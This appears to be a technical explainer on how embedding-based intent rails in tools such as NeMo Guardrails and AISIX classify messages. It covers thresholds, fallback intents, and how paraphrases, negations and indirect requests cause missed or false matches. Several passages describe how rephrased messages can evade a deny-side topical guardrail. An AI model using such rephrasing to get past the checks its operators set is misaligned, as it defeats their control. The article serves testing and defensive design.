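# How rephrased messages slip past or wrongly trigger embedding-based intent rails

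## What an intent rail is and the two ways it can be wrong

An intent rail is a rule that a chatbot applies to a message once its software has assigned that message to a named intent. The intent is what the user wants, such as to track a parcel or to hear an opinion on an election. In an embedding-based intent rail, a developer stores a few sentences that express the intent, and the software labels each new message with the intent of the closest stored sentence. Developers use such rails to keep a chatbot on its subject, or to send a request to the right tool or a prepared reply. These rails can be wrong because the closeness of two texts doesn't always show whether their writers want the same thing.

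Much of the vocabulary comes from NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presents the toolkit, uses "rail" for any specific way of controlling a conversational system, such as keeping it off politics or holding it to a set path. The toolkit's counterpart to an intent is a canonical form, a short label in ordinary language for what a message means, such as "ask about politics". NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a guide to the language developers use to write these rails, describes canonical forms as intents in the classical sense, except that the chatbot may also use labels outside the developer's list.

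### One message, from text to reply

For example, a shop owner might not want the shop's support chatbot, which handles orders, returns and stock, to discuss politics. The developer defines the intent "ask about politics" and gives it three example utterances. An utterance is the raw text someone sends, and an example utterance is one the developer stores to show how users express an intent.

- "What are your political beliefs?"
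- "What do you think of the president?"
- "Who should I vote for?"

Under the rule attached to the intent, the chatbot replies that it only helps with shopping. The chatbot also has ordinary intents with their own examples, such as "Where is my parcel?" for "ask about delivery". Briggs (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, a tutorial on the site of the database company Pinecone, built a nearly identical rail with four examples, including the phrases "left wing" and "right wing". When he typed "what do you think of the president?", the assistant gave its prepared refusal. This was an easy test because one of the stored examples was "thoughts on the president?".

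Suppose a customer types "Which party should I vote for?" The software first runs the message through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list commonly has several hundred numbers, and the encoder is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. The software has already encoded the example utterances, so it only has to encode the new message.

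Next comes the comparison. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top half is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom half is the length of one embedding times the length of the other, and dividing by it means that only their directions matter. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24 on top and 5 × 5 = 25 on the bottom, so their similarity is 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the embeddings are at right angles. A similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a small distance means a high similarity.

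For the customer's message the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stored example | Intent | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Who should I vote for?" | ask about politics | 0.88 |
| "What are your political beliefs?" | ask about politics | 0.61 |
| "What do you think of the president?" | ask about politics | 0.52 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | ask about delivery | 0.14 |

The highest-scoring example is the message's nearest neighbour. If its score reaches a similarity threshold, the rail gives the message that example's intent. With a threshold of 0.70, the message counts as "ask about politics", so the rule applies and the customer reads the refusal. The other two political examples don't affect the result, because the rail uses only the nearest neighbour. Three examples at 0.65 would not have triggered the rule, since none of them reaches the threshold.

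*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the procedure formally, for systems with five or ten examples per intent. Write *u* for the message, *E* for the set of stored examples, *S* for the score and *T* for the threshold. The assigned intent *I(u)* is then

I(u) = class( arg max over e in E of S(u, e) ), if the highest score exceeds T; otherwise "out of scope".

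A request is out of scope if it falls under none of the intents. The fallback is what the system does with such a request. In the shop, the fallback is to let the language model answer normally, so a political question scoring 0.69 reaches the model without being blocked.

The formula above gives every message exactly one label, but some implementations let several rules match the same message, which matters near the boundary. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that directs requests to different language models, in which each embedding rule has its own reference texts and threshold. A rule matches if the message's highest cosine similarity to those texts reaches the threshold, regardless of the other rules. If several rules match, the one with the highest priority normally wins in production. For example, a customer's request to return a mug with the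 president's face on it might score 0.78 against a returns example and 0.72 against a political one. Nearest-neighbour labelling would label it "ask about returns", and the customer would get help. With separate rules, the request would be refused if both scores reached their thresholds and the political rule had priority.

Embedding-based intent rails are appealing because they are fast. Liu and colleagues say that signals requiring a neural network, including embedding similarity, typically take 10 to 100 milliseconds. Rebedea and colleagues reported that their toolkit's full procedure, which prompts a language model in three steps, took about three times the time and cost of an ordinary reply. NeMo Guardrails can choose an intent from the nearest example alone, but this embeddings-only mode is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*.

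### A method built for cooperative users

Intent classification is older than guardrails. Builders of task-oriented chatbots, such as those that book bus tickets or transfer money, needed it to sort each utterance into one of a fixed number of intents. *Learning to Bridge Metric Spaces* (2021) lists it as one of the two main parts of understanding a dialogue, along with slot filling, which extracts details such as a date or an amount. In tools such as Rasa, Microsoft's LUIS and Google's Dialogflow, a dialogue manager then picks the next step from a set that a designer wrote in advance.

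Because each business has its own intents, it rarely has much training data for them, which made comparison with a few examples appealing. *The Devil is in the Details* (2022) describes the common approach as finding the most similar labelled utterance and using only that utterance's label. The shop's procedure does the same but adds a refusal at the end.

In this older setting, a customer who wants to move money benefits when the software recognises the request, and will usually try again in plainer words after a misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues studied two kinds of message that encoders handle poorly, both of which customers send without meaning to mislead the system. Customers often say what they do not want because the system has just steered them to the wrong intent. They also hint at an intent without stating it (implicature) because they do not know what the chatbot can do. For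 example, a customer may write "I am hungry" instead of asking to order food.

Unlike a cooperative customer, someone trying to coax a political opinion out of a shop's chatbot benefits when a rail against politics fails to recognise the request. Accuracy on cooperative customers is therefore weak evidence of how well the rail will handle that person. It is better evidence of how well the rail will handle customers who just happen to phrase things oddly, and a shop presumably has far more of those.

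### Missed matches and false matches

A missed match occurs when a message expresses an intent but the software does not assign it to that intent. A false match occurs when the software assigns a message to an intent it does not express. If a customer asks which candidate would be kinder to small retailers and no political example reaches the threshold, that is a missed match for "ask about politics". If the rail refuses the customer with the president mug, that is a false match. When a chatbot has several intents, one mistake can be both. A political question labeled "ask about returns" is a missed match for politics and a false match for returns, so errors have to be counted separately for each intent.

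Biometrics has a similar pair of terms. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, run software that scores the similarity of fingerprint, face or iris images. They compute a "false match" rate from the scores for different people and a "false non-match" rate from the scores for the same person. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. According to slides from the International Conference on Biometrics (2012), when people claim to be known to a system, as at a locked door, a false match allows fraud, while a false non-match is merely inconvenient. The reverse is true when people claim *not* to be known, as at a casino that bars certain gamblers, because a false non-match lets the wrong person in.

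Intent rails show the same reversal. A deny-side rail refuses messages that resemble its examples. The shop's politics rail is one, and NVIDIA's *Topical Rails* describes another, which stops a chatbot from talking about cooking. For simplicity, that guide stores one example message per forbidden topic, but it warns that performance depends strongly on the number and quality of the examples. An allow-side rail accepts only messages that resemble its examples. The shop could store questions about delivery, returns and stock, and refuse everything else. This would exclude politics without any political examples.

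| | Missed match | False match |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-side rail (examples of politics) | A political message gets through | The chatbot refuses a harmless question |
| Allow-side rail (examples of shop questions) | The chatbot refuses a genuine shop question | A political message gets through |

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an allow-side check that compares each question with passages from railway texts instead of example utterances. The assistant retrieves the passages, computes the cosine similarity between the question and each one, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. Because it averages the scores, it may reject a legitimate question that matches one passage closely but the others poorly. A second check rejects any answer whose average similarity to the passages is below 0.5. An allow-side rail can also work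 without embeddings. In NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, a language model reads written guidelines and labels each message on-topic or off-topic.

The reversal also applies to thresholds. Raising a threshold makes matches rarer, so the rail misses more real matches and makes fewer false ones. This makes a deny rail more lenient but an allow rail stricter. Judging whether a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.7 is strict therefore requires knowing the kind of rail and which encoder produced the scores, since encoders spread their scores differently.

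A message with unusual phrasing, or one that surrounds a short question with a long story, can score low against every stored example. A deny-side rail lets such a message pass unless the developer has chosen a fallback that refuses it, while an allow-side rail turns it away. The allow side is therefore probably safer for keeping politics out, but it also rejects good questions from the shop's customers when they resemble none of the examples. It can still let politics through, since a political message that is mostly about refunds may well land close to a refund example.

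### Wording, intent and answer

A rephrasing can change a message's wording, the intent behind it, and the chatbot's final answer, and these changes are easy to confuse. "Who should I vote for?" might become "If you had a ballot paper, where would your cross go?", which changes the wording but keeps the intent. "I'm not asking who I should vote for, I'm asking where my parcel is" repeats most of a stored political example, but the customer is asking about a delivery. Zhang and colleagues give three examples from food ordering: "I want to order a pizza", "I don't want to order pizza" and "I am really hungry". The refusal shares most of its words with the order, while the remark about hunger shares almost none but expresses the same wish as the order when sent to a restaurant's chatbot.

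The reply a customer sees depends on more than whether the rail matches the message to the right intent. If a political message slips past the rail, the language model behind it may still refuse to answer because it was trained not to take sides. The customer then gets an acceptable reply even though the rail has failed. The software may also assign the right intent but, if the developer has written no fixed reply, have a language model write one, which can still stray into politics.

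*Route Before Response* (2026) deals with this problem in customer-service software where a language model picks the requested action and separate code checks whether the rules permit it. The evaluation scores the chosen action separately from the final path, so a wrong choice counts as an error even when a later fallback hides it. Intent rails need to be scored the same way. To count missed and false matches, a tester has to check the label the software assigns before it produces a reply, because the final reply reflects the whole chatbot.

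## Finding out which component decides the intent

In NeMo Guardrails, the label a tester has to check usually comes from a language model. By default, the toolkit uses the nearest examples only to build a prompt, from which the language model writes the canonical form. The nearest example determines the intent by itself, as in the nearest-neighbour procedure described above, only when the developer has turned on embeddings-only mode.

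Accuracy measured with a similarity threshold is weak evidence of how accurate a model that reads the whole message will be, and vice versa. A rephrasing that pushes a message below the threshold may not change the model's label. The model can also mislabel a message whose embedding is very close to that of a stored example.

### How a language model assigns the intent

An intent rail in NeMo Guardrails is a dialog rail, which acts after the software has interpreted the message. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* places this stage after the input rails, which can reject a message or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. The text that reaches the intent step may therefore differ from what the customer typed. If the developer has defined at least one intent, the software then takes these steps:

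1. It encodes the message and finds the five most similar example utterances among all the stored examples.
2. It builds a prompt from general instructions, a sample conversation, the five examples with their canonical forms, and the current conversation.
3. It sends the prompt to a language model, which writes a canonical form for the customer's last message. The software keeps only the first line of the output.

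Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot which candidate would be better for small retailers. The search might return two political examples and three about orders. The prompt in NVIDIA's Colang guide lists the examples without their scores, so it doesn't show which one was closest. The model may well output "ask about politics" even if an order example ranked first.

The search still limits which examples the model sees. If the shop has forty intents and an oddly worded political question is closest to five examples about orders, the prompt will contain no political examples. The model then has to produce the label "ask about politics" without having seen it, unless it appears elsewhere in the prompt. So rephrasing can cause a missed match on the default path too, though less directly than when a score decides the intent.

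The model can also write a label that the developer never defined. NVIDIA's guide shows a small bot with only one defined intent, "express greeting", and the printed prompt includes an instruction to choose from a list with that one entry. When the user asks for the capital of France, the model writes "ask general question", a label from the sample conversation. This freedom is useful for a general assistant, since no developer can list every subject in advance, but it weakens a rail, because the rule applies only if the model writes the label the developer attached it to.

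### How the nearest example assigns the intent

A developer sets the following keys in the configuration file to let the nearest example decide the intent. The fallback intent is invented for the shop.

```yaml
rails:
  dialog:
    user_messages:
      embeddings_only: True
      embeddings_only_similarity_threshold: 0.75
      embeddings_only_fallback_intent: "ask something else"
```

The software then follows the nearest-neighbour procedure described earlier, so a message that reaches the threshold needs no language model for this step. A message that scores below the threshold receives the fallback intent. If the developer has left the fallback intent empty, the software returns to the default path and a language model writes the label, even in embeddings-only mode.

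The defaults in NVIDIA's configuration reference and NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers* are as follows:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `embeddings_only` | false | Whether the nearest example may decide the intent |
| `embeddings_only_similarity_threshold` | null (no value) | The score the nearest example needs |
| `embeddings_only_fallback_intent` | null (no value) | The intent for messages that score too low |
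| `embedding_model` | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | The encoder |

The threshold of 0.75 comes from an example in an older edition of NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* and is not a default. That edition advises developers to raise it to 0.8 if they see false positives, and says suitable values depend on the model. A newer edition shows only the key that turns the mode on or off. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for versions 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 list no change to intent matching.

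A developer who turns the mode on without setting a threshold should check what happens to unrelated messages. NVIDIA's diagram shows the software using the closest match whenever the mode is on, without checking its score. If the software does this without a threshold, it will give every message the intent of some stored example, however distant. A shop that had stored only political examples would then refuse a question about parcels.

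The older guide also warns developers to use embeddings-only mode only when they provide sufficient examples, but it doesn't say how many. This is probably because the mode depends more heavily on the examples. On the default path, the model can infer what a label means from a single political example and apply it to questions that look quite different. In embeddings-only mode, that example only covers messages whose embeddings lie close to its own. NVIDIA's guide to topical rails, which gives one example per forbidden topic, is therefore a poor template for a developer who plans to use this mode.

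#### What a score of 0.75 means

The toolkit applies the threshold to a converted score rather than the raw cosine similarity. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.embeddings.basic*, the reference page for the search code, the software ranks examples by their exact cosine similarity, then converts this value to a score compatible with Annoy, the search library that the toolkit used before.

The conversion from distance to score could greatly change the cosine a message needs to pass. For embeddings of length 1, Annoy's angular distance is the straight-line distance between them, d = √(2 − 2 cos). Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 1 − d/2. A threshold of 0.75 then requires a distance of at most 0.5, or a cosine of at least 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875. The message "Which party should I vote for?", with its invented cosine of 0.88, would barely pass. With a threshold of 0.8, the required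 cosine would be 0.92 and the message would fail. A tester who computes cosines separately and compares them with the configured threshold could therefore predict the wrong result for many messages near the boundary.

Version 0.14.0 used the Annoy library for search, according to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*, and NVIDIA still listed Annoy as a requirement in the project description for version 0.21.0. Annoy's search is approximate, so it can occasionally miss the closest example. The current code avoids this error by comparing the message with every stored example. If a political message fails to match now, the cause is the scores, the threshold or the choice of examples.

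Changing the encoder has a bigger effect than changing the search. A developer can switch from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to an OpenAI encoder by editing two lines of the configuration, but this leaves the threshold unchanged. Since encoders spread their scores differently, the same threshold of 0.75 could make the rail much stricter or much more lenient.

### What happens on each side of the threshold

The table shows the outcomes in embeddings-only mode with a threshold set. In the deny-side rail, the developer has written a refusal for "ask about politics". In the allow-side rail, the developer has written helpful replies for the shop's intents and wants the chatbot to refuse everything else.

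| Best score | What decides the intent | Deny-side rail (examples of politics) | Allow-side rail (examples of shop questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | The nearest example | The chatbot refuses | The chatbot helps |
| Below it, no fallback intent | A language model | The chatbot refuses if the model writes "ask about politics"; otherwise the message continues | The chatbot helps if the model writes a shop intent; otherwise the message continues and may get an answer |
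| Below it, named fallback intent | The developer's setting | The chatbot follows the rule for the fallback intent; without one, the message continues | The chatbot refuses if the developer has written a refusal for the fallback intent; without one, the message continues |

In this example, the deny-side rail has a threshold of 0.75, and the scores are invented but use the toolkit's own scale. "Who should I vote for, then?" scores 0.91, so the customer gets the refusal. A request to return a mug with the president's face on it scores 0.77 because this rail stores no returns examples that could match it more closely. This false match triggers the same refusal, and no language model processes the message before the rule applies.

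The question about candidates and small retailers scores 0.58. If the developer has left the fallback intent empty, a language model reads the question and may well label it correctly. If the developer has set the fallback intent to "ask something else", the question gets that label whatever it means, and the rail misses it. Leaving the fallback empty therefore means the rail can still catch messages that score too low, but neither setting helps with the mug.

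The effect of NVIDIA's advice to raise the threshold to 0.8 therefore depends on whether a fallback intent is named. Without one, the request about the mug now goes to the language model, which will probably classify it as a return. Some genuine political questions also go to the model, which takes more time and money, and the rail misses only those the model mislabels. With a named fallback intent, the higher threshold still keeps the mug request from triggering the rail, but the rail also misses every political question that scores between 0.75 and 0.8.

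For the allow-side rail, suppose "Where has my parcel got to?" scores 0.93 against the delivery examples, so the chatbot helps. "The thing I bought never turned up" scores only 0.62. Without a fallback intent, the language model will probably write "ask about delivery", and the customer still gets help. If the fallback intent is "ask something else" and it triggers a refusal, the chatbot turns away a genuine customer. A political complaint that is mostly about refunds might score 0.78 against a returns example and get through with or without the fallback intent.

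A fallback intent is only a label, so the developer also has to write a rule that makes the chatbot refuse messages given that label. A refusing fallback also needs stored examples of permitted questions. If the shop had examples only for politics, the chatbot would refuse every message, treating those above the threshold as political and those below it as unrecognised.

### From the intent to the reply

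Once the message has an intent, the software looks for a matching flow. A flow is a sequence of steps that the developer writes in Colang, such as a political question followed by a refusal. The software follows the matching flow if it finds one. Otherwise, it prompts the language model to choose the next step and includes the most similar flows as examples. The software then replies with a prepared text if there is one, and otherwise the model writes the reply.

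The small bot had no flow for "ask general question", so when a user asked for the capital of France, the language model generated both the decision to respond and the answer, Paris. A developer who had expected this bot to handle only greetings would find it answering geography questions. NVIDIA reports that the exchange about France took three model calls, 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The greeting, which had a flow and prepared replies, took one call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens.

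The shop's politics rail can fail in the same way. Suppose the model labels "Which party should I vote for?" as "ask for voting advice". This label fits the message, but the refusal flow is defined for "ask about politics", so it doesn't run. The model may still refuse, since the prompt for the next step could include the politics flow as an example, but the developer can't count on it. Embeddings-only mode avoids this problem when the score is above the threshold, because the intent is then the developer's own label for the nearest example.

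Developers can also turn on the `single_call` setting, which makes the model predict the intent, the next step and the reply in one call. The software still follows a matching flow if one exists, so a rule for "ask about politics" applies when the model writes that exact label. NVIDIA cautions that in this mode the model can only predict bot messages as next steps and can't run actions for intents it has made up.

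#### Seeing which component decided

A tester can use the toolkit's `explain()` function to find out what happened to a particular message. Its conversation history shows the canonical form next to each message, and its summary of model calls names the task behind each call. A language model assigns the intent in the `generate_user_intent` task. If that task is missing from the summary and the developer hasn't turned on `single_call`, the label presumably came from the nearest example or the fallback intent.

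The total number of calls is less informative, because other rails also use language models. In an example from NVIDIA's *Generation Options*, a greeting triggers five calls, and the log includes checks on the user's input and the bot's output alongside the intent step. A refusal from one of those checks could look the same to the customer as one from the politics rail.

Testers also need to know which engine the chatbot runs on. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 describe IORails as an optimised engine for input and output rails. An intent rail is neither, so a test that runs only input and output rails would probably leave it out.

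### Separate thresholds in AISIX

Not every product lets a language model take over when scores are low. AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, sits between applications and the language models they use. Its semantic guardrail makes the whole decision from similarity scores, using two lists of examples with a threshold for each. According to API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the gateway follows these rules:

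- It blocks a text that scores at or above the deny threshold against any deny example.
- If there is an allow list, it also blocks a text that scores below the allow threshold against every allow example.
- It lets everything else through.

The deny list takes precedence, so AISIX blocks a text that resembles a forbidden example even if it also closely matches a permitted one. Suppose the mug request scores 0.52 against a political example and 0.60 against a returns example. If the deny threshold is 0.47, AISIX blocks the request, whereas nearest-neighbour labelling would treat it as a return. The AISIX rule is safer against political messages disguised as shop questions, but it can also block legitimate requests from customers with political merchandise.

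With a separate threshold for each list, the developer can correct one list's mistakes without changing how the other behaves. Raising the deny threshold to 0.55 would let the mug request through, while the allow list would still reject messages unrelated to the shop. AISIX has no default for either threshold and rejects a configuration that is missing a required one. API7's guide uses 0.47 in a deny example and 0.3 in an allow list for shop support, whose examples include "my package has not arrived yet", but presents neither value as a recommendation. Each value is specific to an OpenAI encoder and a set of examples, so comparing it with the 0.75 threshold of a NeMo Guardrails rail doesn't show which is stricter.

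The AISIX gateway scores each user message separately. API7 explains that a short forbidden request inside a long, ordinary conversation would otherwise barely affect the score. The gateway starts with the newest message and by default screens at most eight per request. Scoring messages separately doesn't help when the forbidden request and the ordinary text are in the same message.

The separation creates a problem for allow lists. A customer's "ok, thanks" resembles none of the shop's examples, and AISIX refuses the whole request if even one message fails to match. API7 therefore advises setting the allow threshold below the score of the lowest-scoring message the developer wants to serve. That threshold could be very low, which would admit more unrelated questions. The developer can instead screen only the latest turn, so that earlier asides no longer count, but an aside in the latest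 turn can still cause a refusal.

Short follow-up questions are also hard to judge in isolation. If a user has been discussing two political candidates and asks "And which would you pick?", the question itself contains no political words. NeMo Guardrails' default path has an advantage because its prompt includes the current conversation. AISIX would have to score the question without that context, so a deny list would probably miss it.

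If the encoder is unavailable, AISIX blocks the request by default, though developers can choose to let it through. Testers should check this setting separately, because a refusal during an outage doesn't depend on the customer's wording.

### Average similarity in the railway assistant

The railway-engineering assistant described earlier rejects a question if its average similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and it usually retrieves three. If a question scores 0.70 against one passage and 0.05 against each of the other two, the average is about 0.27 and the engineer gets a refusal. A rail that used the highest score would have accepted the question.

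The decision therefore depends on the retriever, the component that picks the passages, as well as on the wording of the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* reports that the developers chose the threshold after a testing phase. Five testers then tried the first release with 108 questions. They saw the rail's standard refusal even when it was unnecessary, though the paper doesn't report how often. For the second release, the developers combined the embedding search with a search for matching terms and rewrote the language model's instructions. The testers then noted that the refusal appeared at more appropriate times.

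It is hard to tell which of these changes helped. An early version of the model's instructions also told it to refuse questions outside the railway industry, so the model may have caused some of the needless refusals. The revised instructions dropped that sentence. Better retrieval could have raised the average scores too. Without a log of which component refused each question, the improvement is only weak evidence that the similarity check got better.

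The revised assistant also handles follow-up questions differently from AISIX. A language model first uses the chat history to rewrite the question so that it makes sense on its own. For example, it turned "What is the adaptation layer you mentioned before?" into a question about the adaptation layer's role in data transmission. The retriever then searches with the rewritten question. If the similarity check also uses the rewritten question, a vague follow-up is much more likely to pass, but the score will partly reflect the model's wording instead of the engineer's.

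## Why similar wording and the same intent come apart

A similarity threshold can classify every message correctly only if all the messages that express an intent score higher against its examples than all the messages that don't. Encoders often fail to score messages this way, because an embedding depends more on a message's subject and wording than on what its writer wants.

### An example in two dimensions

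Embeddings of two numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose the shop's politics rail stores only "Who should I vote for?", with the embedding (1, 0), and three customers send the messages below. The embeddings are invented, and each has length 1, so its similarity to the stored example is its first number.

| Message | Embedding | Similarity | Does the customer want voting advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
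| "Who ought to get my vote?" (paraphrase) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | Yes |
| "I'm not asking who I should vote for" (negation) | (12/13, 5/13) | 0.92 | No |
| "I've got my ballot paper here and I'm stuck" (indirect request) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | Yes |

The rail should match the paraphrase and the indirect request but not the negation. A threshold of 0.60 or lower wrongly matches the negation, and a threshold of 0.95 misses the indirect request. A threshold of 0.75, the kind of middle value developers often pick as a compromise, is the worst choice here because it causes both errors. The rail refuses the customer who said she wasn't asking for voting advice and lets through the customer who wants it.

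Converting the cosine similarity to another scale, as NeMo Guardrails does, doesn't help because the messages keep the same ranking. The ranking changes only if the developer changes the encoder or the stored examples.

### A test on three intent datasets

Zhang and colleagues measured how often real encoders put messages in this order. They took test messages from three public datasets: BANKING77 (questions to a bank), HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) and CLINC150 (a wider mix of tasks). The number in each name is the number of intents.

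They tested four encoders. One was paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2, a general model for comparing sentences. Another, the Intent-Aware Encoder, was trained on utterances paired with intent names. The other two were the base and large versions of Instructor, which encodes each text together with a written instruction about the task.

#### How the team made the messages

The team used language models to write negations and indirect requests for every intent. GPT-4 was unreliable when simply told to negate a message. For example, it changed a question about whether an airline had restrictions on carry-on bags to ask whether the airline had no restrictions, which still expresses the same intent. The team therefore wrote negated intents by hand and had GPT-4 edit each original message to fit one. For the indirect requests, GPT-3.5 proposed ten situations per intent, and GPT-4 wrote three messages for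 each situation without seeing the original messages.

The negations therefore kept much of the original wording, while the indirect requests were written from scratch, which accounts for some of the difference in wording. Keeping the wording is probably realistic for negations, since people who reject an intent tend to name it. But real customers may hint at an intent in words closer to the stored examples than the words GPT-4 used.

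Eight annotators then checked a sample of 60 messages of each kind, with three judgements per message. After the team dropped messages with missing judgements, 52 of 59 indirect requests conveyed the intended intent by majority judgement, as did all 59 originals and 9 of 59 negations. However, annotators had to answer yes if there was any possibility that the message conveyed the intent, and the guidelines counted "I have an interview in Boston" as a request to book a flight. The result therefore shows that the indirect requests were plausible, but not that a reader would have thought of that intent first. The annotators also judged 15 of 40 indirect requests to be explicit, so some were less indirect than intended.

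#### The triplet test

Each test case has three messages: an original *u*, a message *p* with the same intent, and a negation *n*. Write *f* for the encoder and *D* for cosine distance. Over *N* triplets, the success rate is

(1/N) Σ 1[ D(f(u), f(p)) < D(f(u), f(n)) ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so an encoder succeeds when the message with the same intent is closer to the original than the negation is. The two-dimensional example fails because the indirect request is 0.40 from the stored example, while the negation is only 0.08 from it.

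Zhang and colleagues call this the hard version because the negation is an edited copy of *u*. In their easy version, distances are measured from *p* instead, so the encoder succeeds when D(f(p), f(u)) < D(f(p), f(n)). The negation loses its advantage there because it isn't an edited copy of *p*. The table gives the range across the four encoders.

| Message used as *p* | Hard version | Easy version |
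|---|---|---|
| Indirect request | 2.0–3.9% | 67.3–71.0% |
| Ordinary message with the same intent | 19.1–24.0% | 84.3–87.5% |

Random distances would succeed about half the time, so an encoder that scores 2% is reliably putting the negation closer. The second row may worry a developer more, because those messages contain no deliberate hints. The negation was still closer than a normal request for the same thing in roughly four out of five triplets.

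The hard version resembles an intent rail in embeddings-only mode, with *u* as the stored example. In at least 96% of triplets, no threshold on that one example could accept the indirect request and reject the negation. A working rail should do better because it stores several examples, and an indirect request that is far from one may be close to another. Customers also rarely negate a stored example almost word for word, as GPT-4 did in this test. The percentages therefore aren't error rates for rails, though the test is good evidence of how encoders weigh wording against intent.

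A separate task compared each message with the name of its intent and the name of a negated version, such as staying at the current song instead of skipping it. Between 78% and 87% of negations were closer to the negated name. The embeddings therefore contain usable information about negation, even though the distance to a single example doesn't show it. Some of the remaining errors were messages that reject an intent without a plain "not", such as "i mistakenly set an alarm". The encoders did worse on indirect requests, with 57% to 74% closer to the right name.

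#### Choosing among all the intents

The team also tested whether the encoders could pick the right intent from the whole list. For each intent, they averaged the embeddings of ten examples and the intent's name, then assigned each message to the intent with the closest average. Accuracy was 83–86% on the original messages and 28–34% on the indirect requests. With only the names, it fell to 61–68% and 22–29%. Examples helped much less with indirect requests, presumably because the examples were mostly direct. A rail that uses the nearest example instead of an average could give somewhat different results.

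The paper cautions that some indirect requests fit several intents. "Set the mood please" could be a request to change the lights or to play music, but the dataset accepts only one answer. To see how much this mattered, the paper had GPT-4 choose from the five intents that Instructor-large ranked highest, plus the correct one. GPT-4 was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Instructor-large.

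This comparison favours GPT-4, which chose from at most six options that always included the right answer, while the encoder chose from the full list. GPT-4 still missed almost half of the answers, which suggests that the labels are a large part of the problem. For example, the message "i can't decide what to have for dinner" is labelled as a request to flip a coin, although offering a recipe would also be reasonable. The encoders' accuracy on indirect requests with one clear meaning is therefore probably higher than 34%, though the data don't show by how much.

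These results come from encoders published in 2023 or earlier. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover newer encoders but use other tasks, so they don't show how a current encoder would score on the same triplets. They do help explain how each kind of rewording moves an embedding and identify which old weaknesses remain.

### Indirect requests and how encoders learn

Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that it should place close together and pairs that it should place far apart. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual pairs mostly teach surface meaning. Some pairs come from datasets of sentences that people rated for similarity. Others come from datasets that record whether one sentence follows from another, with pairs such as a sentence about a boy jumping on a skateboard and one about a boy doing a skateboarding trick. The largest source is search data, which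 pairs queries with the documents that answer them. An encoder can learn to handle most of these pairs by matching topics and near-synonyms.

That training suits paraphrases better than indirect requests. "Who ought to get my vote?" replaces words in the stored example with others that appear in similar contexts, so its embedding should stay close to the example's. "I've got my ballot paper here and I'm stuck" describes a situation, and a reader has to work out why someone would tell a chatbot about it to recognize it as a request for advice.

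A message's intent also depends on which chatbot receives it. "I am hungry" amounts to an order in a restaurant's chatbot but could be a complaint about the diet in a diet app's chatbot. Without an added instruction or context, an encoder gives both messages the same embedding, so a developer can't expect it to lie near the right example in both chatbots, however good the encoder is.

Newer encoders have improved on implied meaning. Sun and colleagues recast existing language-understanding datasets as classification and similarity tasks, and these are some of the results for implicature:

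| Method | Accuracy on implicature |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.5% |
| Bag-of-Tokens (a baseline that uses only the words present) | 56.5% |
| S-BERT, an older encoder | 61.7% |
| OpenAI's large encoder | 76.0% |
| Linq-Mistral, an encoder built from a language model | 80.3% |

The older encoder beat the word-based baseline by 5 points, and Linq-Mistral beat it by 24. This suggests that today's encoders are better at picking up hints than those of 2023, although the authors think some of the gain comes from wording that happens to go with the right answer. In these tasks, a classifier can also learn to use whichever parts of an embedding carry the hint, whereas an intent rail's cosine similarity combines every part into one number. An accuracy of 80% on these tasks therefore doesn't mean that a rail would catch 80% of indirect requests.

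One objection to the paper's argument is that encoders don't need to interpret hints, because a language model can do that better. According to the paper, embeddings shouldn't replace language models, but they often determine what a later component receives. In NeMo Guardrails' default path, for example, the embedding search picks the examples in the language model's prompt.

### Paraphrases and changes of style

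Encoders handle paraphrases better than hints, but paraphrases still cause errors. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model rewrite the texts in existing benchmarks and measured how far the scores of 16 encoders fell. Some rewrites changed the wording, by paraphrasing, translating into another language and back, or switching between formal and informal style. Others changed the length or translated the text into another language.

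On 19 English datasets, changes of wording lowered the encoders' scores by 4.1 points on average, and changes of length lowered them by 5.0. Translation lowered them by 16.1, but this matters only for chatbots whose customers write in a different language from the examples. The table shows five of the eleven encoders in the English test.

| Encoder | Original score | Wording changed | Length changed |
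|---|---|---|---|
| All-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 66.4 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 63.2 | −3.3 | −0.7 |
| Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small | 71.5 | −3.9 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.8 | −4.7 | −6.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 73.3 | −4.1 | −6.4 |

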